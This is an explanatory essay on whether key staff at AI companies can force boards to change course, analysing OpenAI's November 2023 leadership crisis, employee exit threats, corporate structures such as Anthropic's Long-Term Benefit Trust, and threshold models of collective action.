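# Whether employees acting together can redirect an AI company, and which corporate structures can withstand them

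## Formal control, key staff, and the claim that no corporate structure can hold them

Employee power over an AI company is the ability of the people who build its systems to change what the company does without having the formal authority to decide. The subject drew wide attention in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft. Altman returned within days. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe a more recent episode at the company.

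OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have adopted unusual legal arrangements to protect a public mission alongside investors' returns. If staff can overturn a board's decision by threatening to leave, those arrangements protect the mission less than their wording suggests, whether the staff want more caution than the board or less.

### Who holds formal control

Formal control is the legal power to appoint directors, dismiss the chief executive and set policy. In an American company, several groups share it. Stockholders elect the directors, who form the board. The board manages the business or oversees the people who do. The chief executive runs the company from day to day and answers to the board.

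Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's rules are fairly typical. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts every corporation under the direction of its board unless the company's charter (its "certificate of incorporation") provides otherwise. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any or all directors, with or without cause. The bylaws or the board set the terms on which officers, including the chief executive, serve. According to the state's guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, business decisions generally belong to the board, though some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. The subchapter allows directors to rely on employees' reports and the company to lend employees money, but it gives employees no vote.

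AI companies have added to this pattern, for example with a nonprofit parent, a charity without owners that controls a business. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes how the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the for-profit OpenAI Group and holds a significant equity stake in it.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that directors of an ordinary corporation, by contrast, may have to pursue the highest price reasonably available when they sell control of the company. The balancing duty is hard to enforce. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*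 subchapter, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over it (in a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less). Directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit is supposed to help. The form therefore gives directors more lawful choices, but it does not change who appoints them or stop engineers from leaving.

A purpose trust serves an aim rather than named beneficiaries. Anthropic has one, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust and the stockholders each elect part of the board, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority. Delaware law allows a charter to give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. *Mission guardians* are directors or trustees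 who can put the mission before investors' returns and whom investors do not appoint.

Founders can hold formal control too. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Under its proposed structure, seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through a single special share, while the trust elected most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. That power would come from the company's own rules rather than from the ability to leave.

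### Power without a vote

*Effective control* is the ability to decide what the company does, whatever its legal documents say. A board can resolve to train a new model, but the directors need people who can train it, and those people may resign.

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) explains this power through bargaining theory. Each side's strength depends on how much it can harm the other by refusing to agree, and on how well it can avoid or withstand harm itself. In an AI company that harm is uneven. When skilled researchers leave, the company loses their skills, has trouble replacing them, and cannot keep the work going with a skeleton crew, while many of the researchers can find similarly well-paid jobs elsewhere. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, advising researchers to "vote with their feet" because there are not enough of them to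 go round.

Belfield also uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between *exit* (leaving an organisation) and *voice* (trying to change it from within). The option to exit strengthens employees' voice, because managers have more reason to listen to people who could leave.

Belfield acknowledges several limits to this account. Few technology workers belong to unions, and non-disclosure agreements make it harder to complain in public. Staff would lose bargaining power if the supply of trained people grew faster than demand, or if the work shifted from research towards more routine implementation. The evidence also covers only 2013 to 2019, and the campaigns in it concerned military work, ethics and conduct at work. It explains how staff win concessions on such matters, but it does not show that they could overrule a board on who runs the company.

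Not every employee has this leverage. *Key staff* are the employees without whom the company could not continue its main research and product work at a comparable pace. They might be a few dozen people or most of the workforce.

### The claim

The boldest version of the idea comes from a short comment on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. *Ben Millwood's Quick takes* (2019) is a running page of brief posts on the site. On 21 May 2024, Millwood asked there whether OpenAI's recent troubles were specific to that company or whether organisations with a similar structure, such as Anthropic, should expect the same.

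A user named "huw" replied the next day that the troubles were structural, though particular people and circumstances had exploited them. OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's trust should in theory provide roughly the same oversight, huw wrote, but Altman's rebellion, Microsoft's financial dominance and the workers' collective power had taken the decision away from OpenAI's board. According to huw, the same kind of coup could happen at Anthropic, with its investor Amazon in Microsoft's place, but only if Anthropic's leaders and workers both wanted one, which huw thought a lot less likely.

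huw then argued more generally that, in some sense, "no corporate structure can protect against all of the key employees ..." to take their productivity elsewhere. "Only a state-backed legal structure really has that power," huw added. On this view, anyone worried about a bad outcome would have to trust the people at Anthropic or press for legal restrictions on AI work.

The claim comes from a few sentences in a forum thread, supported by one example. If a popular chief executive, a rich investor and a united staff all pushed the same way in 2023, the outcome cannot show that the staff alone would have been enough. The claim is also limited, because huw wrote of *all* the key employees, which leaves open what a company can do against half of them.

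For this claim, a *state-backed legal structure* is a rule or body whose force comes from public law and so does not depend on the company's consent. Corporate charters do not qualify, even though courts enforce them, because a company chooses its charter and the charter does not bind people at other companies. The clearest case of a state-backed structure is a legal restriction on AI work, because it would still apply to the staff at their next employer.

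### What it means to withstand a threat

Whether a corporate structure can protect a company depends on what it has to protect. *Redirecting* a company means getting it to make, reverse or abandon a decision about its leadership, products, customers or pace when it otherwise would not have. A structure *withstands* key staff if it keeps a decision in force when they unite against it and the company can still carry the decision out.

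A hypothetical case shows why the last clause is there. Larkfield, an AI company, has just trained a new model, and its board decides to test it for six months before selling it. Eighty engineers, the only people who know the system well, want to sell it now. They say they will all join a rival unless the board drops the tests.

If the board gives in, the engineers have redirected the company, even though the same directors remain in office with the same legal powers and could order tests on some other product the next day.

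Suppose instead that the board refuses and the eighty leave. The order to test remains in force, and nobody sells the model. But Larkfield cannot carry out the order, because the people who could have run the tests now work for the rival and the remaining staff cannot run them.

Larkfield will finish the tests and remain a working AI company, and so withstand the threat, only if enough of the engineers stay or capable replacements arrive in time. Even a charter that no court would set aside guarantees only the directors' authority.

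Decisions to hold back are a partial exception. If Larkfield's board had resolved never to sell the model, the company could have kept that resolution even with no staff left. That would be enough if the board only wanted to stop Larkfield itself from selling something dangerous, but it might not keep such a model off the market, because the eighty engineers could build another one for the rival. This distinction matters because mission guardians are likely to face decisions of this sort.

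The eighty made a *joint exit threat*, a declaration by many employees that they will leave together unless a demand is met. Ordinary turnover involves no such demand, and a company can usually replace people as they leave. Even departures on principle can be turnover in this sense. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. People who leave one at a time may cause an employer considerable trouble, but they don't make it choose between meeting a demand and losing many employees at once.

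Strikers also give their employer a choice, but they plan to return. The 20,000 Google employees and contractors who stopped work for a day in November 2018 to protest sexual harassment and misconduct did not need other jobs. A joint exit threat usually needs a *destination employer*, an existing or new company that would hire the departing staff. If the staff carry out the threat, the company may lose them permanently, and a competitor may gain them.

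Investors take over a company through formal control, by buying or voting shares to replace the directors. Staff can force the same change without owning shares by threatening to leave. Both kinds of pressure can also occur together, as in 2023, when Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and the company its staff threatened to join.

### The argument and what would refute it

huw did not set out the reasoning in steps. Rebuilt as an argument, it runs as follows:

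1. The company cannot carry out its direction without its key staff.
2. The key staff can act together.
3. Another employer can soon make them productive.
4. Nothing the company adopts for itself can stop them leaving or make leaving pointless. So whoever holds formal control must give way or lose the company.
5. Only the state can do better.

The argument's intermediate conclusion is only that the board faces a dilemma, and the board might choose to lose the company rather than give in. The argument also assumes that the staff care enough about their demand to go through with leaving, or at least that the board believes they do.

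Whether a company has staff it cannot do without, and how many, is an empirical question, even though dependence on "key staff" looks true by definition. A company that lost most of its senior researchers and kept up its pace, with new recruits or AI systems doing the work, would refute the premise that such a group exists. Replacement by AI is a serious possibility. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a business plan built on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

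The size of the group also affects joint action. A few dozen people can agree over a weekend, but a company may be able to win enough of them back one by one. Several thousand are harder to replace but also harder to unite. Evidence would count against the second premise if it showed that staff with a shared grievance regularly split, or that managers can win over enough of them with money or promises.

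The premise about the new employer concerns how soon a departing team would have the equipment to resume its work. Employees take their skills with them, but they cannot lawfully take the company's computers, data or trained models. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing, all of which would stay with the company. If a departing team needed years to get back to where it had been, carrying out its threat to leave would hurt the team nearly as much as the company. A rival with idle computers and a model of its own could shorten that wait.

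The premise covers all company-made structures, so one counterexample would disprove it. A counterexample would be a company that used its own charter, contracts or pay to keep a decision in force despite united opposition from key staff, and that kept working afterwards. A board that only stayed in office would not qualify. Commenters in the thread suggested two candidates, non-competes (promises not to work for a rival after leaving) and garden leave (a paid notice period away from work), but huw doubted that either would hold.

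The claim about the state could be wrong in two ways. Rival employers might all adopt the same restraint without any law, leaving the staff with nowhere useful to go, although no single company could arrange this alone. Or a state might pass a restriction, and the key staff might continue the same work in another country.

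## OpenAI, November 2023: staff threaten to move to Microsoft

The claim that no corporate structure can withstand united key staff rests mainly on what happened at OpenAI from Friday 17 to Tuesday 21 November 2023. For two years, outsiders had to rely on public statements and leaks to reconstruct those events. Far more came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused Altman and others of abandoning the nonprofit's mission and Microsoft of helping them. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and the court ruled against Musk, KQED reported.

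The lawsuit brought out sworn testimony and private messages from most of the main participants. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, warned that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's case. Even so, a text message sent during the crisis is usually better evidence of what its writer wanted than a recollection given two years later.

### The dismissal

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board formally controlled the business (the company changed its structure in 2025). Four of its six directors dismissed Altman: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI since 2019. It could block some major decisions, such as a merger, but it had no seat on the board.

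Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for his fellow directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Toner testified that the board acted because of a pattern of behaviour, including resistance to its oversight, rather than a single incident (Fortune, 2026). McCauley confirmed specific incidents in her deposition, including Altman's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release and a false statement that the legal department had exempted a new model from safety review, according to *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026).

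The four directors signed Altman's termination on 16 November and told Murati that evening that she would be interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon the next day, ten or fifteen minutes after Murati had told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In public, they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

Brockman, whom the directors had removed from the board, resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers. That weekend, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

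### Microsoft's weekend

Before Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, Nadella promised to stand by the partnership and by Murati's team. He made the promise on the Friday in his first public comment, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), and added that Microsoft had access to all the OpenAI technology it needed for its plans.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had designed a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and prepared the papers to file when the Washington state office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed". Nadella sent Smith's message to Altman, who replied "kk".

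The directors were looking for alternatives too, and discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI, but no merger took place. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) quotes Toner as calling this worth considering among a "set of difficult options". If OpenAI's own staff left, the board would most need other researchers able to continue the work, and a merger could have provided them.

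Meanwhile, Altman was negotiating his return. He and Murati exchanged 78 messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning about what the directors might accept. At about 2:30 a.m. she told him that things looked "very bad". The board had decided to replace her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and announced that it stood by Altman's dismissal.

Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, "together with colleagues", to lead a new AI research team. He later said in a deposition that this was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been OpenAI's people going to Microsoft's competitors.

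### The letter and Sutskever's change of side

The staff's letter to the board became public on Monday 20 November. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures among roughly 770 employees. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 people had signed by the end of the day, which is 97% of the company.

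According to the text printed by Money Central, the staff made three demands. All the current directors had to resign. Before leaving, they had to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". They also had to reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise the signatories would "imminently" move to the new Microsoft subsidiary, where they wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone. The staff were jointly threatening to leave for a named employer, although they left themselves some room by writing that they "may choose to resign".

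Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, thereby demanding his own resignation from the board and the return of Altman, whom he had voted to dismiss three days earlier. He said in his deposition that he changed his mind because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". At the trial he called his reversal "a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

He also had a lot of money to lose. His vested stake in OpenAI, which he already owned outright, was worth about $4 billion at the time, but he testified that he had not been worried about it. His explanation is plausible, since a chief scientist would hardly need a financial motive to want his laboratory to survive, but outsiders cannot tell whether the money also influenced him.

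Early that morning Murati texted Scott that Sutskever's signature had brought them close to having the board resign. She was too optimistic. Three of the four remaining directors still opposed Altman's return, and at the end of Monday they were holding out against nearly the whole workforce.

### The new board

As the settlement took shape on Tuesday, Altman exchanged messages with Nadella, Scott and Smith about who might join a new board. The Microsoft executives gave their views freely, according to a version of the messages with the names restored, which GeekWire published after Nadella testified. Scott's response to the suggestion of Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, was a "strong, strong no". Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because both had ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI.

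He also testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it, according to GeekWire. Legally he was right, because the outgoing directors made the appointments, as Bret Taylor later told the court. But they were choosing successors while Microsoft was offering jobs to their entire staff, so picking a candidate Microsoft disliked would have put the whole deal at risk.

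But Microsoft's influence had limits. The new board consisted of Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Microsoft had not suggested any of the three in the messages, and Smith thought Summers was too "mercurial" to be a safe choice. Altman was unhappy with the arrangement too, but told the others he would accept it to save the company.

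OpenAI announced Altman's return as chief executive that night. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman came back without a board seat and faced an internal investigation into his conduct before the dismissal (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*). He regained his seat in 2024.

The staff therefore got what they most wanted, but one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman kept a seat, and the new board could examine the complaints against Altman. These concessions to the directors may help explain why the three holdouts gave way on Tuesday, after 747 signatures had failed to persuade them on Monday.

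### What hiring everyone would have cost

Microsoft never had to carry out its plan, but the messages include an estimate of its cost. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested stake. In his deposition, Nadella confirmed an estimate of roughly $25 billion to match the employees' pay and their unvested equity (the part they would normally forfeit by leaving). The $25 billion was nearly twice Microsoft's total commitment to OpenAI.

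Divided among 770 employees, $25 billion comes to an average of about $32 million each, but holdings were very unequal, so most staff would have received much less. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Brockman acknowledged holding around $30 billion of OpenAI shares by 2026, when the company was worth many times more than in 2023.

Most of the $32 million would have replaced wealth that the employees already had, or expected to have, at OpenAI, so it was not a wage. They had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and observers thought the sale would collapse without Altman. At that valuation, the employees' $29 billion would have been about a third of the company.

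The estimate omits several costs. Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, points out that Altman held no equity, so Microsoft would have had to reward him separately, and that it might have paid OpenAI's other investors to avoid lawsuits. He guesses the total at $30 billion to $35 billion, which excludes computers and the months lost in moving. But Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology, and a company without them would have got less for the same money.

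Scott did not publicly promise to match everyone's compensation until Tuesday, the day the board gave way. The 747 employees who signed by Monday night had been assured of jobs but, as far as the public record shows, had no guarantee about compensation. The promise could still have influenced the directors, because it removed one of the main reasons to think that staff would stay at OpenAI.

### What moved the directors

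According to the staff's letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever later confirmed the substance of this under oath. He testified that executives warned at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission, though he recalled her wording as even more direct. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was one of them.

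Her position was less strange than it sounded to the staff. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. That aim would be just as worthwhile if the company disappeared. A director who believed that Altman could not be trusted with such a technology might reasonably prefer to see OpenAI close rather than have him lead it.

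Murati's messages suggest that the others took a similar view that weekend. When Altman asked whether it was time to send the staff's letter, she replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi". She was describing her opponents to an ally during a negotiation, so her wording may be unfair to them. But her account fits the board's decision to appoint Shear when it already knew that many employees were likely to leave.

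Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", which strengthened Altman's position (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

Toner's words suggest that the offer made a mass departure more likely and changed its consequences. A director worried about safety could have accepted the staff scattering, since that might have slowed the work. But if they all went to Microsoft, much the same people would keep building much the same systems under Altman, and the nonprofit would have no say. The second effect is an inference from her remark about the mission, but it explains how a board prepared to lose the company could still have a reason to back down.

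Toner was explaining a defeat, and losing to one of the world's richest companies is more comfortable than losing to one's own employees. McCauley gave Microsoft and the staff roughly equal weight. She told the court that the board reversed course once the staff began to side with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the earlier arrangement, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Sutskever spoke of the destruction of OpenAI, which the staff's departure would have caused wherever they went.

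### Which causes the result needed

By Sunday evening, Altman was popular, investors were lobbying for him, many employees had declared their loyalty, and the board had still not explained itself. The directors appointed Shear anyway, so these four factors may have contributed to Altman's return but were not enough to cause it by themselves.

Over the next two days, Microsoft made its public offer, staff issued their letter, Sutskever changed sides, Microsoft promised to match pay, and the two sides reached a compromise over the new board. It is impossible to tell from the timing what the letter would have achieved without the offer, because they came within hours of each other and the staff relied on the offer in the letter itself.

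Staff unity was almost certainly necessary for Altman's reinstatement. Nadella had no vote on it, and he testified that he made the offer because employees were planning to leave en masse. If only a third of them had been willing to go, Shear would still have had a company to run, and Microsoft would have had good reason to keep working with it, as Nadella had promised on the Friday.

The staff probably also needed somewhere to go, though it need not have been Microsoft. Nadella feared that Altman and Brockman would start their own company or join a rival. On Monday, Murati asked him for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI. Those alternatives could also have emptied OpenAI, but more slowly and in several directions. Only Microsoft was offering to take everyone at once. The prospect of staff leaving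 for different companies might still have frightened Sutskever enough to change his position, since he wanted to save OpenAI. Toner's testimony suggests that it would have been less persuasive to her.

Microsoft's role as an investor mattered mostly because it led Microsoft to offer the staff jobs. Few other employers had billions of dollars and much of their product line at stake in OpenAI. The venture capital firms had a smaller known role. Fortune (2023) published a reporter's understanding that one of them had helped draft the staff's letter, but employees who were already threatening to resign could presumably have written one themselves.

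Altman's standing with the staff is harder to discount, because they were demanding his return. He gave them a single simple aim and someone to follow. It is hard to imagine 97% of them signing a letter to reinstate a chief executive they disliked, or agreeing so quickly on a policy question that divided them.

The board's silence surely helped Altman. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* describes employees who stayed up all night debating what to do, frustrated at how little they had heard about the dismissal. Nadella also said he never got a specific explanation, and he thought jealousy or miscommunication might have been the cause. The directors had a long memo and a list of incidents. If they had shared some of this on the first afternoon, some staff might have hesitated.

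But Murati, who had supplied many of the complaints, and Sutskever, who had written them down, knew them best, and both signed the letter. Murati had even heard the directors repeat their reasons on the Sunday night. Good reasons might have prevented the revolt from becoming unanimous, but once it had, they did not stop even the people who had provided them from signing. By then OpenAI's survival through the week was in doubt, and the original complaints had little bearing on that.

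### Were the staff led from above?

On a more sceptical reading, it was Altman and his allies who overpowered the board, using the employees to do it.

The messages give this reading some support. Altman knew about the staff's letter before the board received it and asked Murati whether to send it. She later called it "our petition". According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", though her account is second-hand. In the letter, staff also asked for Taylor, whom Altman had proposed before the crisis, to join the board.

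Toner evidently thought that the executives could have swung the staff the other way. She said Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising "that she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati never told her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision. If Murati had told staff this on Friday, as interim chief executive, doubtful employees would have had someone else to follow.

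The first resignations and threats came within a day of Altman's dismissal, before there was a letter to sign. Many employees posted the same slogan, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The Guardian reported that one researcher wrote that the company was united and that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". An organised campaign can encourage such statements, but it would have drawn few of them if most of the staff had wanted Altman gone.

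Most likely, the staff's anger was real and the executives directed it. This is consistent with the premise that key staff can act together, since senior executives and the head of research are themselves key staff. But Altman, his senior team and Microsoft were all on the employees' side, so the case gives no evidence about what employees could have done if those parties had opposed them, for example if employees had wanted Altman to delay a product that Microsoft was waiting for.

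### How far the board withstood the threat

The board did not come close to withstanding the staff. The directors reversed the dismissal within five days rather than uphold it and let the staff leave.

The weakest result is for a board to keep only its legal authority, and by that measure OpenAI's outcome was mixed. On 22 November the nonprofit board still had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and no court or investor had taken it away. But three of the four directors who had used that power on 17 November had left the board. In the hypothetical Larkfield case, the directors gave in to their engineers but kept their seats.

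The directors could have refused to take Altman back. Shear was already in office, and nothing in OpenAI's rules obliged them to reverse the dismissal. But the company would have been left with perhaps two dozen employees. If Murati described their aim correctly, the directors wanted to keep Altman away from the most powerful AI systems, but they could dismiss him only from OpenAI. By Monday, Microsoft had a subsidiary ready for him and jobs for everyone who had signed.

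## When a threat to leave together is believed

Within four days of Altman's dismissal in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave. Many employees of other AI companies have signed letters, and some have resigned alone, but a threat on that scale is rare. Whether key staff can act together effectively depends on what leads people with a shared grievance to risk their jobs at the same time, and on what makes a board believe they will leave.

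### Why one resignation rarely moves a company

According to Belfield, bargaining power comes from being able to harm the other side and to withstand harm oneself. A researcher who resigns alone is weak in both respects. The company can usually carry on without one person, while the researcher gives up a salary and often some unvested shares.

Resigning also ends the leverage a researcher had from threatening to leave, because they can no longer offer to stay in return for a concession. In Hirschman's terms, exit ends the employee's voice inside the organisation.

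A resignation can still attract attention. Fortune (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI's dangers, two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he had said. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. Both stayed, so Anthropic faced public criticism but no threat of a mass departure.

Leaving can also remove the people who care most. *Exit vs Voice*, an economic model of how to make companies behave better, finds that exit is less effective than voice in a competitive world. The model covers investors who sell their shares and customers who boycott, so it does not apply directly to staff. But a company can fill a protester's job with someone who has no objection to the work.

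Employees could achieve more by acting together, but each has a reason to leave it to the others. If 300 engineers force their company to delay a dangerous product, an engineer who stayed silent gets the delay too, at no risk. Economists call this the free-rider problem. One more signature on a threat to leave seldom decides the outcome, so people need some other reason to sign, such as conviction or loyalty to colleagues.

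The problem is less severe for a joint exit than for most protests, because people who stay behind may be left in a ruined company. In 2023, many OpenAI employees stood to lose a chance to sell shares if the company fell apart, so staying was no longer the safe choice once most of their colleagues seemed ready to leave.

### How a petition tips

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains how such a turn can happen suddenly. In his model, each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must act before that person will. His main example is a riot, but he also applied the model to strikes. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than tenured teachers, because they face more danger if only a few people strike.

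Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot whatever the others do, one will riot after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person who needed to see one rioter needed to see two instead, only the first person would riot, although the two crowds are almost identical.

The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose 400 employees of an AI company are deciding whether to sign a letter threatening to resign, and everyone can see how many have signed. The middle column below gives the number of signatures each group wants to see before signing.

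| Employees | Signatures they want to see first | With an outside job offer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 23 |
| 110 | 90 | 56 |
| 160 | 200 | 178 |
| 40 | will never sign | will never sign |

Without the job offer, the first 20 employees sign and the next 30 follow. Signing then stops at 50 names, because the next group won't sign until it sees 60. The board sees that one employee in eight has signed and may conclude that the rest are content.

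Now suppose that ten of the 40 people who wanted 60 signatures will settle for 50. They sign, which brings the total to 60, and the other 30 in their group follow. At 90 signatures the next 110 people join, and at 200 the next 160 do. The small change in what ten people required raises the final count from 50 to 360, or 90% of the staff.

In Granovetter's general model, F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have joined by step t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. He also tried a bell-shaped spread of thresholds in a crowd of 100, keeping the average at 25. As he widened the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

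He therefore warned against inferring individual attitudes from the total. The 97% of OpenAI's staff who signed in 2023 probably included people who signed only because almost everyone else had. By the same reasoning, a petition that fails at 50 names does not show that the other 350 employees support the board.

Granovetter's rioters respond to what they have already seen, but employees can also act on what they expect. If all 400 expected 300 colleagues to sign, 360 of them would sign even with their original thresholds. Changing what employees expect of their colleagues can therefore add as many signatures as changing how willing they are to sign. The slogan that OpenAI's employees posted during the crisis may have worked this way.

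Alexander Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, used a similar signal in February 2026. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he describes posting in an internal channel to oppose unrestricted military use of the company's AI. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He then approached them privately about a petition, which gained about 250 signatures in a day or two.

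Friendships within teams may help a revolt spread through a laboratory, or they may confine it to the first team. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man will riot once half of the crowd has joined, but only 48 people out of 100 have. He knows 20 of the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting. If he gives friends double weight, he in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, enough for him to join. But when Granovetter's team added friendships to the crowd in which all 100 would otherwise have rioted, the most common result in most of their simulations was a single rioter.

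### What a job offer changes

An outside job matters so much because it reduces what an employee would lose by being fired, and so lowers the share of staff who must sign before that employee will. Let B be what the employee gains from signing whether or not the demand succeeds, such as a clear conscience or colleagues' respect, and let C be what the employee would lose along with the job. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of losing the job is 1 − x, where x is the share of staff who sign. The employee signs if B is at least C(1 − x), so the threshold is 1 − B/C, which falls as C falls.

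Someone whose B is half of C will wait until half the staff have signed. If another company guarantees everyone a job, C falls, which lowers every threshold above zero except those of people who gain nothing from signing. The right-hand column of the table shows that if C is cut by only a tenth, 50 people sign immediately and the letter again reaches 360 signatures. The 40 people who would never sign still refuse, because a job offer cannot make them support a demand they dislike.

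The offer also makes the revolt harder to stop. In the version where ten people became bolder, the letter would have stopped at 49 names or fewer if any one of the first 50 people had not signed. With the job offer, managers could talk ten of those first 50 out of signing and the letter would still reach 350 names.

Managers can raise thresholds again by paying people to stay. Turner thinks this is the weakness of large coalitions, because Google's chief executive would not have to persuade everyone. A few senior people might accept retention bonuses of $15 million, and the rest would then stay too because they were unsure how committed anyone else was. Granovetter calls such a collapse a "reverse bandwagon".

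Google may have believed a threat of this kind at DeepMind in 2017. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* quotes a New York Times account in which DeepMind's founders, worried about what Google would do with their inventions, tried to break away. Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. This does not prove that they stayed because of the money, as Google also had the formal power to refuse a separation.

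### What the board has to believe

Even a nearly unanimous letter works only if the directors expect to lose more from the departures than their decision is worth to them. The expected loss is roughly the number of signatories multiplied by the chance each will leave and by the damage each departure would do.

Suppose the directors of the 400-person company would rather abandon their decision than lose 120 average employees. They can ignore 50 signatures even if they believe every one. Faced with 360, they should give way if they expect more than a third of the signatories to leave. A guaranteed job elsewhere helps the staff by adding signatures and making each one more believable. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer in 2023 made the employees' threats much more credible.

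Signatures are weak evidence of willingness to leave. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about being able to control the pace of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Employees risk little by signing a letter their employer endorses, and this one included no threat to resign. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) notes that the signatories accepted that slowing down alone was not viable for any company. People who believe this have little reason to threaten their own employer for not slowing down alone.

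Who signs also matters. Turner thought Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, but might care if it lost ten people, or even one, whom it would struggle to replace. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, hoping Dean would threaten to leave if Google sold its AI to the Pentagon without firm limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Several senior colleagues signalled that they would take a stand if Dean did.

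Google signed the deal in April 2026, and Dean stayed. Turner infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave, so the episode does not show whether the threat would have worked. A coalition built around one person does not need to unite hundreds of employees, but it fails if that person won't act.

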